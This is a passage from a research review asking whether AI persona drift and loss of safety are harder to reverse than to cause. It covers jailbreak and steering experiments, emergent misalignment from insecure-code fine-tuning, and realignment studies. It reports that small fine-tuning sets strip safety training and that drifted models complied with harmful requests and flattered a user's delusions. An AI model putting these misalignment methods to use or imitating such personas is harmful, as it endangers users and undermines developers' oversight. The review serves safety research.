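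The push and the return can both be measured in tokens here, and the return took fewer. Twenty-five harmful tokens were enough to bring refusal below 10% in several models, and a marker a few tokens long reversed the effect of 500 harmful tokens. The tokens aren't equivalent, because training has given the marker a special role and normally only the developer can insert it. Still, the result shows that a model can refuse after a long harmful answer. A simple classifier applied to the activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and the two kinds became easier to separate as the answers grew longer. Every new reply in a conversation starts with the same marker, which may be one reason why the models in *Old Habits Die Hard* often went back to refusing without any correction.

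Ordinary words can also work. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text and write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model scored each reasoning step, and the system inserted "Wait, think safely" whenever a step looked unsafe. On one set of harmful requests, this cut one model's harmful answers from 63.3% to 5.7%, while accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed. Allowing the phrase only in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The researchers did not test inserting it only in later steps, so the experiment can't show whether a late correction would have been harder.

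The content of the phrase mattered, since "Wait, think again" did not redirect the reasoning. Drawing up to 20 candidates for the next step and keeping the safest also failed without the safety phrase, but two candidates were enough with it. Under these requests, the models almost never produced a safe step without the phrase, but adding those few words made one likely.

### Practising the return

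Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how strongly the opening of a model's reasoning affects its answer. They gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from either a much less safe model or a safer one. For the three models that received both kinds of opening from other models, the unsafe opening lowered the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points on average, and the safer one raised it by 14. The effects were about the same size, but each trial began from a fresh request, so none tested returning a model that had already drifted.

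The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers, and gave the model a flawed opening to its reasoning on half of the safety-related requests. The model had to abandon that reasoning to earn the reward. Comparison models had the same training without the flawed openings. In later tests where the answer began with harmful reasoning, the comparison models gave safe answers 79% to 81% of the time, and the models trained with flawed openings did so 98% to 99% of the time. When the flawed reasoning reappeared twice within the same answer, the Llama-based comparison model fell to 70%, while the Llama-based model trained with flawed openings stayed at 97%.

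Practice at recovering from unsafe openings produced the improvement, since training with safe openings gave worse results than training with none. A model given a safe opening can earn its reward by continuing, so it doesn't practice recovering. Giving every safety-related request an unsafe opening was also worse than doing so for half of them, because the model then had little chance to learn to begin safely on its own. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics and reports that practice on failed beginnings makes models better at recovering from early mistakes.

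Developers can therefore choose how easily a model returns, but they have mostly used this to restore refusal. A model that readily abandons a harmful answer may never have been trained to drop an oracle persona, and could be much slower to do so.

Peng and colleagues also trained models to go from refusing back to helping. They opened the model's reasoning with excessive caution on harmless requests that sound alarming, and the model had to recover and help. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the Llama-based model's helpfulness on one set of such requests from 90% to 78%. When trained in both directions, the model scored 92% and was also safer on harmful requests.

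## Steering a model's activations away and back

Recovery training makes a model better at returning by changing its weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and an experimenter can switch it off between one word and the next, so it is a good way to test whether a model stays in a drifted persona after the steering stops.

### What remains when the steering stops

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) finds a direction with the difference-of-averages method described earlier, scales it to length 1, and adds a multiple of it to the activations at one middle layer for every token. The model always picks the most probable next token, so only the steering strength can make two replies differ. A run at zero strength serves as the control.

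If an activation had only two numbers, the average might be (4, 1) with a trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering along this direction with a strength of 2 turns an activation of (0.5, 3) into (2.5, 3), and steering with a strength of −2 turns it back. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

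Steering therefore has no lasting effect when the text is fixed. Its effects can last through text the model wrote while steered, because that text stays in the context.

The software also keeps a second, less visible store, a cache of numbers computed for each earlier token. It uses this cache when processing later tokens so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation each time. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. If someone steered the model while it processed those positions, the cached numbers may still carry the effect after the steering stops.

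How much an edit affects later tokens through the cache seems to depend on the edit. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cache once, at every layer, after the model has read the prompt, and that change continues to influence the tokens that follow. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, to stop it from opening new paragraphs with doubts about its own work. Between the 6th and 10th paragraphs, the share that opened with doubt fell from 41.8% to 0.4%. The steering could affect the other 95% or more of the tokens only through the cache, and they changed very little. An experimenter can remove any effect stored in the cache by clearing it and having the model reread the text.

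The effect of text is harder to discount, because steering a single token can shape a whole reply. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply towards refusal. The model refused to answer, and the activations for the later, unsteered tokens looked like those of an ordinary refusal. This fits the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that the opening words of a reply largely determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues did not try to reverse the refusal partway through, so we don't know whether steering one token back towards an answer would have been enough.

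Steering for many turns can also fill the context with damaged text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a chosen concept throughout 20-turn conversations and kept the cache from turn to turn. With ordinary difference-of-averages steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a more refined method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%. After a conversation steered the ordinary way, a model would have to recover from the repetition as well as from the concept.

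### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed study of steering and personas is *The Assistant Axis* by Lu and colleagues, which used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "leviathan", and had each model answer 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial answers, so one role could give two points. This produced between 377 and 463 points per model.

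They then looked for the directions along which these points differ most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the second end. The Assistant Axis is a slightly different direction, calculated as the average for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles.

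Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on a role. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named the company that built it when asked where it came from, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the models write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made persona jailbreaks less effective. Without steering, these jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked without a jailbreak.

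The researchers also measured drift without any steering. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The assistants stayed within their normal range when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They drifted most when users asked them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of their experiences, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept them in the assistant persona.

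### Latest message or previous position?

If a drifted persona sustained itself, a model's position on the axis should depend on where it was a turn earlier. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this by converting 15,000 user messages into numerical representations of their meaning and using these to predict where the model's next reply would fall. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

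That is evidence against strong persistence. If each message only shifted the model from its previous position, the message should predict the movement well and the new position badly, but the researchers found the reverse. However, they didn't include the previous position among the predictors, and successive messages tend to be similar. A message about machine consciousness probably follows several others on the subject, so it also carries information about the earlier conversation.

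A rough calculation suggests that strong persistence is unlikely, but that moderate persistence fits the figures about as well as none. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the rest is noise that doesn't carry over between turns. If the model carried none of its position over into each new turn, the effects of neighbouring messages would need a correlation of about 0.56 to produce the 10% figure for movement. If it carried over half, the same two figures would require a correlation of about 0.68. If it carried over nine-tenths, they would require about 0.94, meaning that neighbouring messages had almost identical effects. Adding the previous position to the prediction, or giving the same message to models with different histories, would distinguish moderate persistence from none.

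Another of their experiments does relate an earlier position to later behaviour. The model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the system prompt that assigned the role was still in the context, so the model was still under the original push when it answered the harmful request.

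Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which Qwen left the assistant persona and returned. The user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position dropped at once. Questions about the broker's background pushed it lower. Enough questions on topics such as how a hobby trader should do research brought it back into the assistant's range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently given unethical help earlier in the conversation.

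The jailbreak was still in the context, and nobody had told the model to drop the role, so ordinary requests for help can evidently bring a model much of the way back. It took one message to cause the drift and several to reverse it, but the first was much stronger. It was a jailbreak written to change the model's persona, while the later ones only asked for information. The model's position on the axis looked normal after the return, but it still complied with half of the requests for a fake passport, whereas harmful answers were rare at the clean baseline. The axis leaves out part of what makes a persona harmful. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but "demon" gave many more harmful answers.

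How-to questions may also bring back assistant-like answers without ending the drift, since almost any model answers them like an assistant, whatever its earlier drift. Testing whether the broker persona had gone would require a question that favours neither persona.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

Constant steering pushes a model towards the assistant even when it is already there. Lu and colleagues instead propose activation capping, which acts only when the model strays:

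h ← h − d·min(h·d − τ, 0)

Here d is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·d is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2d and raises its position to 5. If the model is at 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The best results came from setting τ near the assistant's average position and capping several layers at once: 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

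Capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved them slightly. The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was awakening, and the uncapped model told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same user messages, the capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

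These results concern preventing drift, because capping was on from the first token and the capped model never wrote the drifted replies that a returning model would have to read. Switching capping on at the tenth turn would test a return. If it then worked as well as it does from the start, the drifted text would have little influence on the model. If the model's activations kept falling below the limit and the formula had to add a large correction at every token, the size of that correction would measure how strongly the text was influencing the model.

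### Steering after training and during it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares preventing persona drift caused by training with reversing it. The researchers extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the models on data that brings out these traits. Even training on wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to make things up.

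The first remedy was to finish the training and then subtract the direction for the unwanted trait from the model's activations whenever it wrote. This reversed the change in character but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The second remedy, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during training. Training adjusts the weights until the model fits its examples. If the steering already supplies the evil in those examples, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit them. Preventative steering kept the models' behaviour good and lowered their MMLU scores little or not at all.

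The loss of ability is probably a side effect of steering, so it does not prove that a drifted persona is harder to undo than to avoid. Subtracting a direction from the activations at every token disturbs the model even where no correction is needed, and Anthropic had seen similar losses in earlier work on steering. One could test this by subtracting the same direction from a model that never had the bad training. If its MMLU score falls by as much, the bad training does not explain the loss.

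The comparison also doesn't measure hysteresis, because it compares the two remedies with each other and not with the original push. That push consisted of training examples, which have no common unit with steering strength. It also continues during steering, since the altered weights still affect every token, so the trait should return as soon as the steering stops.

Steering strength is a doubtful measure of how far a model has drifted. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared successful steering with the change that occurs naturally when a prompt sets the model the task properly. The added vector had to be 26 times as large as the typical natural change at that layer to make Llama translate into Spanish, and 77 times as large to make Qwen turn verbs into the past tense. Steering by the natural amount had almost no effect.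 At least in these two cases, steering got the model to the right answer without recreating its natural internal state. Steering a drifted model back to the assistant's behaviour may likewise leave it in a state that no ordinary conversation would produce.

### Clusters and attractors

Several papers describe personas or concepts as attractors in activation space. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses "attractor" to mean a state that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A system with two attractors under the same conditions would be bistable, so these claims bear on whether a drifted persona can sustain itself.

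In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) found that prompts about the same concept end up with similar activations partway through a model. Questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom share few words, but by layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B their activations lie close together, and those for questions about Star Wars form a separate cluster. The paper models this with a map that brings points closer together each time it is applied. A one-dimensional example is x → 0.5x + 3. Applying it repeatedly gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25 when starting from 0, and 13, 9.5 and 7.75 when starting from 20. Both sequences approach 6.

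A map of this kind has exactly one resting point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. Chytas and Singh fit a separate map to each concept, so the two clusters show that different subjects lead to different resting points. Similarly, two nutrient loads can produce a clear lake and a murky one without any hysteresis. Bistability would require a single map with two resting points. The repeated steps they describe are also the layers that process one text, whereas a persona has to persist from one reply to the next.

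*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) applies the idea to character. Vasilenko started with a 609-word Russian document that defines an AI agent's identity, memory and priorities, then wrote seven paraphrases of it and seven documents of similar form for other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. At layer 24 of Llama, the average distance between activations was 0.0070 among versions of the first document and 0.0221 between them and the others. Seven paraphrases of a financial analyst's description also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0084, so most of the effect is a general property of paraphrases. Vasilenko claims only that the documents lie close together, not that anything pulls the model towards them.

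The clustering also depends on averaging the activations over the whole document. At the last token alone, where the model would begin its reply, paraphrases were no closer to one another than to documents about other agents. The result is therefore better evidence about the documents than about the model's state when it begins to reply.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* follows conversations over time, but it tracks the meaning of the text rather than the model's activations. When two different models debate, each drifts towards the region where its partner usually ends up, and some models shift much more than others. Where a model ends up thus depends partly on the other speaker. The paper also recounts Anthropic's report that two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk freely went from philosophy to mutual gratitude to near-wordless symbols in over 90% of conversations.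 An end state that almost every conversation reaches is a good candidate for an attractor. Showing that the assistant persona is a second attractor would require other conversations to stay in it indefinitely under the same conditions, including the same partner.

Finlayson and colleagues come closest to showing two basins side by side. They took an activation from real text, rotated it gradually in a chosen direction, and passed each version through several layers. Where neighbouring versions came out bunched together, the layers were absorbing small disturbances. Where they spread apart, there was a barrier. Along the refusal direction, many tokens had two basins separated by a barrier, with activations from refusals in one and activations from compliant replies in the other.

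The same method found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the basin affects what the model writes. When Finlayson and colleagues chose the steering strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, 77.9% of the next tokens on general web text were Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. English, the main language of the training data, had by far the largest basin. If the assistant persona also had a larger basin than other personas, returning to it might be easier than leaving it, but nobody has mapped personas this way. The researchers also did not compare the strengths needed to cross a barrier in each direction.

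These basins would explain why weak steering often does nothing and slightly stronger steering suddenly works. They don't by themselves make a persona last, because the model computes new activations for every token. The basin that an earlier token's activations fell into can influence the new ones only through the text and the key-value cache.

### One test in both directions

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry for facts rather than personas: it was easier to make a model's correct answers wrong than to correct its wrong ones. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and prompts that it sometimes completed correctly and sometimes wrongly. Replacing one activation in a correct answer with its counterpart from a wrong answer made the result wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The opposite replacement corrected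 a wrong answer in at most 33.3%. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%.

Akarlar concludes that wrong answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The study has a good design, using the same intervention in both directions, but it reports controls only for correcting wrong answers, not for corrupting right ones. Inserting an activation from an unrelated prompt corrected 12.5% of wrong answers, and trying again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. On prompts that the model usually gets wrong, almost any disturbance might spoil a correct answer, while only a few specific changes can repair a wrong one. The asymmetry may therefore reflect how rare correct answers are, just as returning to refusal seemed easy in *Old Habits Die Hard* because refusals were common.

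The evidence that correction must be sustained over several steps is weaker still. Correcting one step at layer 20 worked in 3 of 24 trials (12.5%), and correcting four steps worked in 8 of 24 (33.3%). But in another part of the same study, correcting one step at that layer worked in 29.2% of trials.

### The missing sweep

No published study seems to have raised steering strength and then lowered it within one conversation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how strength changes next-token probabilities, without considering earlier steering. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) starts each answer with strong steering and lets it fade, which avoids disrupting the later steps of long reasoning, but it has no matching increase in strength to compare with this decrease.

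The evidence-accumulation account predicts a hysteresis loop even if the model has no second stable state, because replies written under strong steering stay in the context and act as examples of the drifted persona. A useful experiment would therefore have to separate the effect of those replies from other possible causes of the loop.

An experimenter could run the up-and-down sweep described earlier, but keep lowering the steering strength below zero until behaviour returned to the clean baseline. At each step, they would ask the same test questions in a temporary copy of the conversation. Comparing the strengths at which behaviour crossed the same threshold on the way up and on the way down would show whether the return was harder. Repeating the downward half with neutral text in place of the steered replies would show how much of any difference between the two directions was caused by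 those replies.

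## How much training it takes to misalign and realign a model

Fine-tuning allows a fairer comparison than steering because researchers can count the training examples used to misalign a model and to realign it. The published results conflict on which takes more. In one experiment, 140 good examples undid the effect of 6,000 bad ones. In another, 13 bad examples greatly weakened a model's safety training, and up to 950 good ones only partly realigned it. Much of this conflict arises because the researchers tried to minimize the number of good examples in the first experiment and the number of bad ones in the second.

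### Returning GPT-4o with 140 examples

Wang and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become emergently misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples. They fine-tuned it on secure code, using four examples per step, and tested it on 44 questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four examples make 140. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after 35 steps.

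We can't conclude that misaligning the model takes 43 times as much training as realigning it, because the 6,000 examples were the whole training set and misalignment may have appeared long before the end of it. The ratio also depends on the unit. At the paper's usual batch size of 64, misaligning the model took about 94 steps, less than three times the 35 steps it took to realign it. Steps may be the fairer unit, because common training methods scale each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate (the setting for how far the weights move per step) and much less on the number of examples in the batch.

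To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with only 64 active for each token. They steered the model with 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that give the model a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

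This feature helps to explain how training on code can change a model's character. When Wang and colleagues added it to the original model, the model predicted the bad advice in their training sets more accurately, so training on bad advice can reduce the model's errors by strengthening the feature. Adding it made almost all the sets of correct advice harder to predict, so training on correct advice should weaken it again. Both kinds of training would then adjust a character the model already has, as in the persona selection account.

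The feature that best misaligns a model isn't always the best one for realigning it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds similar features in several smaller open models, but subtracting the strongest one failed to realign Qwen and Gemma 2. Strengthening features that the bad training had suppressed often worked. After bad medical training, strengthening a feature for claiming the assistant's role cut Llama's misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%.

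GPT-4o also recovered less fully in 35 steps than the main score suggests. On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehaviour became less common during realignment, but some were still above baseline after 180 steps. The model realigned with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code, and its toxic persona feature never fell fully to baseline. Health advice seems to have removed most of the change in character but left more of the coding habit that caused it than secure code did.

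Another experiment in the same paper shows that the order of the examples matters. Wang and colleagues trained fresh copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. A model trained on 4,500 insecure code examples mixed with 1,500 secure ones still became mildly misaligned. Yet 140 secure examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model that had already been trained only on insecure code. The number of secure examples alone can't explain both results. Training moves a model towards whatever fits the current data, and during realignment all of that data was secure code.

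An experiment could therefore raise and then lower the share of bad data used to train a single model, training at each share until the model's behaviour settled. Wang and colleagues started every mixture from the original GPT-4o, so their results cover only the upward half of such an experiment.

### How early misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give a better idea of how little training can misalign a model. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 insecure-code examples, 128 per step, and fine-tuned matching copies on secure code. At intervals during training, they had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned once it scored significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart.

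The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was still safe at step 8 (about 1,000 examples) in both of its training runs, but deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. In the other runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe point came between steps 12 and 36 (about 1,500 to 4,600 examples). Some models can therefore probably be misaligned with fewer than the full 6,000 insecure-code examples, but a few dozen are unlikely to be enough at these settings.

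If GPT-4o had become misaligned as early as DeepSeek did, misaligning it would have taken a little over 1,000 examples, several times the 140 it took to realign it. But it would have taken only about ten training steps to misalign, compared with 35 to realign. Neither ratio is reliable, because the two models had different training settings and the two papers stopped counting at different points. Schreiber and Goldstein counted until misalignment was first detectable, while Wang's team counted until almost none was left.

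On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so most of the training went into teaching them to write insecure code. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models sooner, at 39% progress on average, probably because such advice is much closer to the harmful behaviour that the test measures. How much training it takes to misalign a model therefore depends heavily on how directly the examples show that behaviour.

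How misaligned a model becomes also depends on the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Most models in the study did not become misaligned when trained on insecure code. Two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one of the two. The other seven could not have been used to test realignment, because they had no misalignment to reverse.

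### Answer length and the speed of the return

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 questions about personal finance, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one sequence, the model trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In the other, it trained on safe, risky and then safe answers. They tested it regularly on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each.

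At first, realigning the model seemed to take very little training. Misalignment rose quickly in the risky phase and dropped sharply within about 40 examples of the safe phase. When the researchers trained only a minimal LoRA adapter, the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training. That would have been a striking effect of training history, since the same data had misaligned the model the first time.

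The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with new safe answers of matching length, the realigned model could become misaligned again. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared. However, the results section mostly covers the loss of resistance to a second misalignment, and it gives no new count of the examples needed for the slower realignment.

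The paper doesn't explain how length produced these effects. Long answers may simply provide more training, since a model learns from every token, and forty answers of 300 tokens contain three times as much text as forty of 100. Length could also be a cue that separates the two kinds of training, so that the model learns a long, careful style along with the safe advice. Matching the lengths removes both effects at once, so it can't show which was responsible.

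This is a good reason to check the GPT-4o result, but it doesn't overturn that result. Rao and colleagues used a much smaller model, different data and LoRA, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-4o's weights. If the secure code was longer than the insecure code, length could account for part of the fast return. Length would not easily explain why the toxic persona feature also became less active, or why datasets as different as code and health advice both worked. Repeating the 35 steps with secure code of matched length, and again with neutral text of the same length, would show how much of the return depends on the content.

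*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also found the return in newer OpenAI models. The study misaligned and then realigned three sizes of GPT-4.1, using both code and trivia questions. Harmful answers rose and then fell in every case but one, and the largest model recovered most strongly. Realignment with code failed in the smallest model, nano, which scored as more harmful after realignment than before it.

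### Thirteen examples out, hundreds back

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained models to comply with harmful requests, which is a more direct push than training them on insecure code. They compared six training methods on four open models and tested the trained models on 1,900 harmful questions. Their unsafety score is the share of questions that received an unsafe answer, as judged by a majority of three models.

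LoRA training on 13 examples, each shown five times, was enough to substantially weaken the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Neither model was fully safe to begin with. LoRA training on the full set of 390 examples raised Llama's unsafety score from 0.35 to 0.74 and GLM's from 0.25 to 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues tried to realign the models with 950 examples from one public dataset or 500 from another. Recovery was usually partial, and it was particularly poor with the smaller dataset. This isn't strong evidence that the return is harder, because they varied only the size of the misalignment set and didn't test whether 50 or 100 good examples would have worked as well as 950. It would also be wrong to compare 950 with 13, because the models they realigned had been trained on all 390 misalignment examples.

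The realignment examples were also less direct than the misalignment examples. The misalignment set pairs each harmful answer with a standard refusal, so the two contrast sharply. The public datasets used for realignment only record which of two answers people consider better, and the better one need not be a refusal. This weaker contrast could explain some of the difficulty of realigning the model.

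The best training method differed between the two directions. ORPO, a form of preference training, was the most effective way to misalign models, raising the average unsafety score from 0.29 to 0.75. DPO, another form, was generally best at realigning them, except after a push with LoRA or a compressed version of it. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β·[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference copy of the model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two answers counts. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 4 and the rejected one's falls by 10. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.44, although the model has become less likely to give either answer. ORPO adds a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer itself.

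DPO is poor at teaching harmful compliance partly because it can make refusal less likely without making a harmful answer likely. When Zhang and colleagues translated Gemma 2's internal activations into words for one harmful question, they found that DPO had replaced firm refusal with hesitation, while ORPO had replaced it with harmful content. For realignment, they suggest that DPO's comparisons generalise better than imitation, which makes a model copy the surface wording of the good examples. That explanation fits the results, but misalignment and realignment also used different data, so which method works better may depend more on the kind of examples than on the direction of training.

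Realignment could also reduce the model's ability. Llama's average score on general tests was 76.4 before the push and 77.1 after ORPO, whereas realignment with DPO generally lowered the scores of misaligned Llama models. In the worst case the paper describes, realigning one model with LoRA lowered its score from 77.5 to 55.8, mostly because the model stopped following the required answer format.

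### Five rounds of misalignment and realignment

Zhang and colleagues also misaligned and realigned Llama over five rounds, using ORPO each time. Both misalignment and realignment became less effective from round to round, and the scores after each drew closer together. The model's general ability declined slightly.

The researchers repeated the series using the misalignment dataset for realignment too, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This is the best-matched comparison in the paper, because both directions used the same questions, answers and method. It produced the strongest realignment of the three datasets, so much of the earlier difficulty in realigning the model probably came from the data. The effects of misalignment and realignment training still shrank over the rounds, and the researchers conclude that the process is not reversible.

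Llama's loop narrowed over the rounds, whereas a magnet swept repeatedly between the same two fields keeps tracing the same loop. The same examples had less effect in the fifth round than in the first, so earlier training had changed how the model responded to further training as well as how it behaved. But misaligning and realigning the model both became harder. Each round also had a fixed amount of training, so longer training in the later rounds might have restored the full effect.

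The results were worse with the 500-example dataset, the weakest of the three. The first round of realignment lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63, and in later rounds the score settled near 0.77 whether the training was meant to misalign or realign the model. More training on that dataset could not return the model to safe behavior, although other examples could.

### Push and return side by side

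Other studies that tested whether a small amount of training could restore a model's safety found that it could. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines models that lose some of their safety through fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen safety example brought models back to their earlier level of safety, however many harmful examples they had been trained on.

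| Study | Model | Push | Return | Result of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 insecure-code examples (about 94 steps) | 140 secure-code examples (35 steps) | 0.1% misaligned answers |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | same | 140 health-advice examples (35 steps) | 0.5% misaligned answers |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1 | just over 1,000 insecure-code examples (8 steps still safe) | not tested | – |
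| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | up to 6,000 risky-finance examples | about 40 safe-finance examples | sharp drop, but speed largely lost once lengths matched |
| *The Art of (Mis)alignment* | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 harmful examples enough, 390 before realignment | 500 or 950 preference examples | partial recovery |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | two model families | 100 harmless examples | 10 safety examples | harmful compliance down to 0% |
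| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | two model families | 5,000 harmless examples | 50 safety examples | recovery |
| *Safety at One Shot* | several, including Llama-2-7B | 100 harmful examples, and other amounts | 1 safety example | back to earlier level |

The studies that tested whether a little training could realign a model found that it could, and the one that tested whether a little training on harmful examples could misalign a model found the same. None of them reports the smallest effective amount of training in both directions for the same model, with the same training settings and the same criterion for success, so we can't tell from the table which direction is harder.

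*When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests that the number of examples needed to realign a model grows much more slowly than the number used to misalign it. When the paper used 50 times as many examples to misalign a model, realigning it took only five times as many. Later examples in a large set probably add little, because the model has already learned most of what they teach. Overshoot therefore makes the push look harder here, because the surplus examples add to the total without moving the model much further, whereas in the toy conversation described earlier it made the return look harder.

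A better measure of the push might be how well the model has learned the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) find in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rises as the model's error on its training examples falls, across several models and datasets. Among models with similar training error, the learning-rate schedule made little difference to misalignment. Researchers could use training error to match a push with a return that the model has learned about equally well, even if the two datasets differ in size.

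### Is it cheap to return to heavily trained behaviour?

The returns in the table that needed little training may only have had to restore behavior that the push suppressed, because developers train a model to be a safe assistant on far more examples than a later push contains. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, starting a reply with "I'm sorry" made harmful answers much rarer without any further training, which suggests that the push left much of the earlier learning in place. Rao and colleagues also found that training on safe answers required smaller adjustments to the weights than training on risky ones, although the safe answers were longer, which may partly explain this.

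But it isn't obvious which behaviour is more heavily trained. Pretraining is much larger than safety training, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites the view that models tend to spring back towards their pretrained behaviour, which would mean that misaligning a model takes less training than realigning it. Emergent misalignment doesn't look like a simple return to pretrained behaviour, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the scores of misaligned and pretrained models on the same questions correlated at only about 0.3, and their average scores usually differed.

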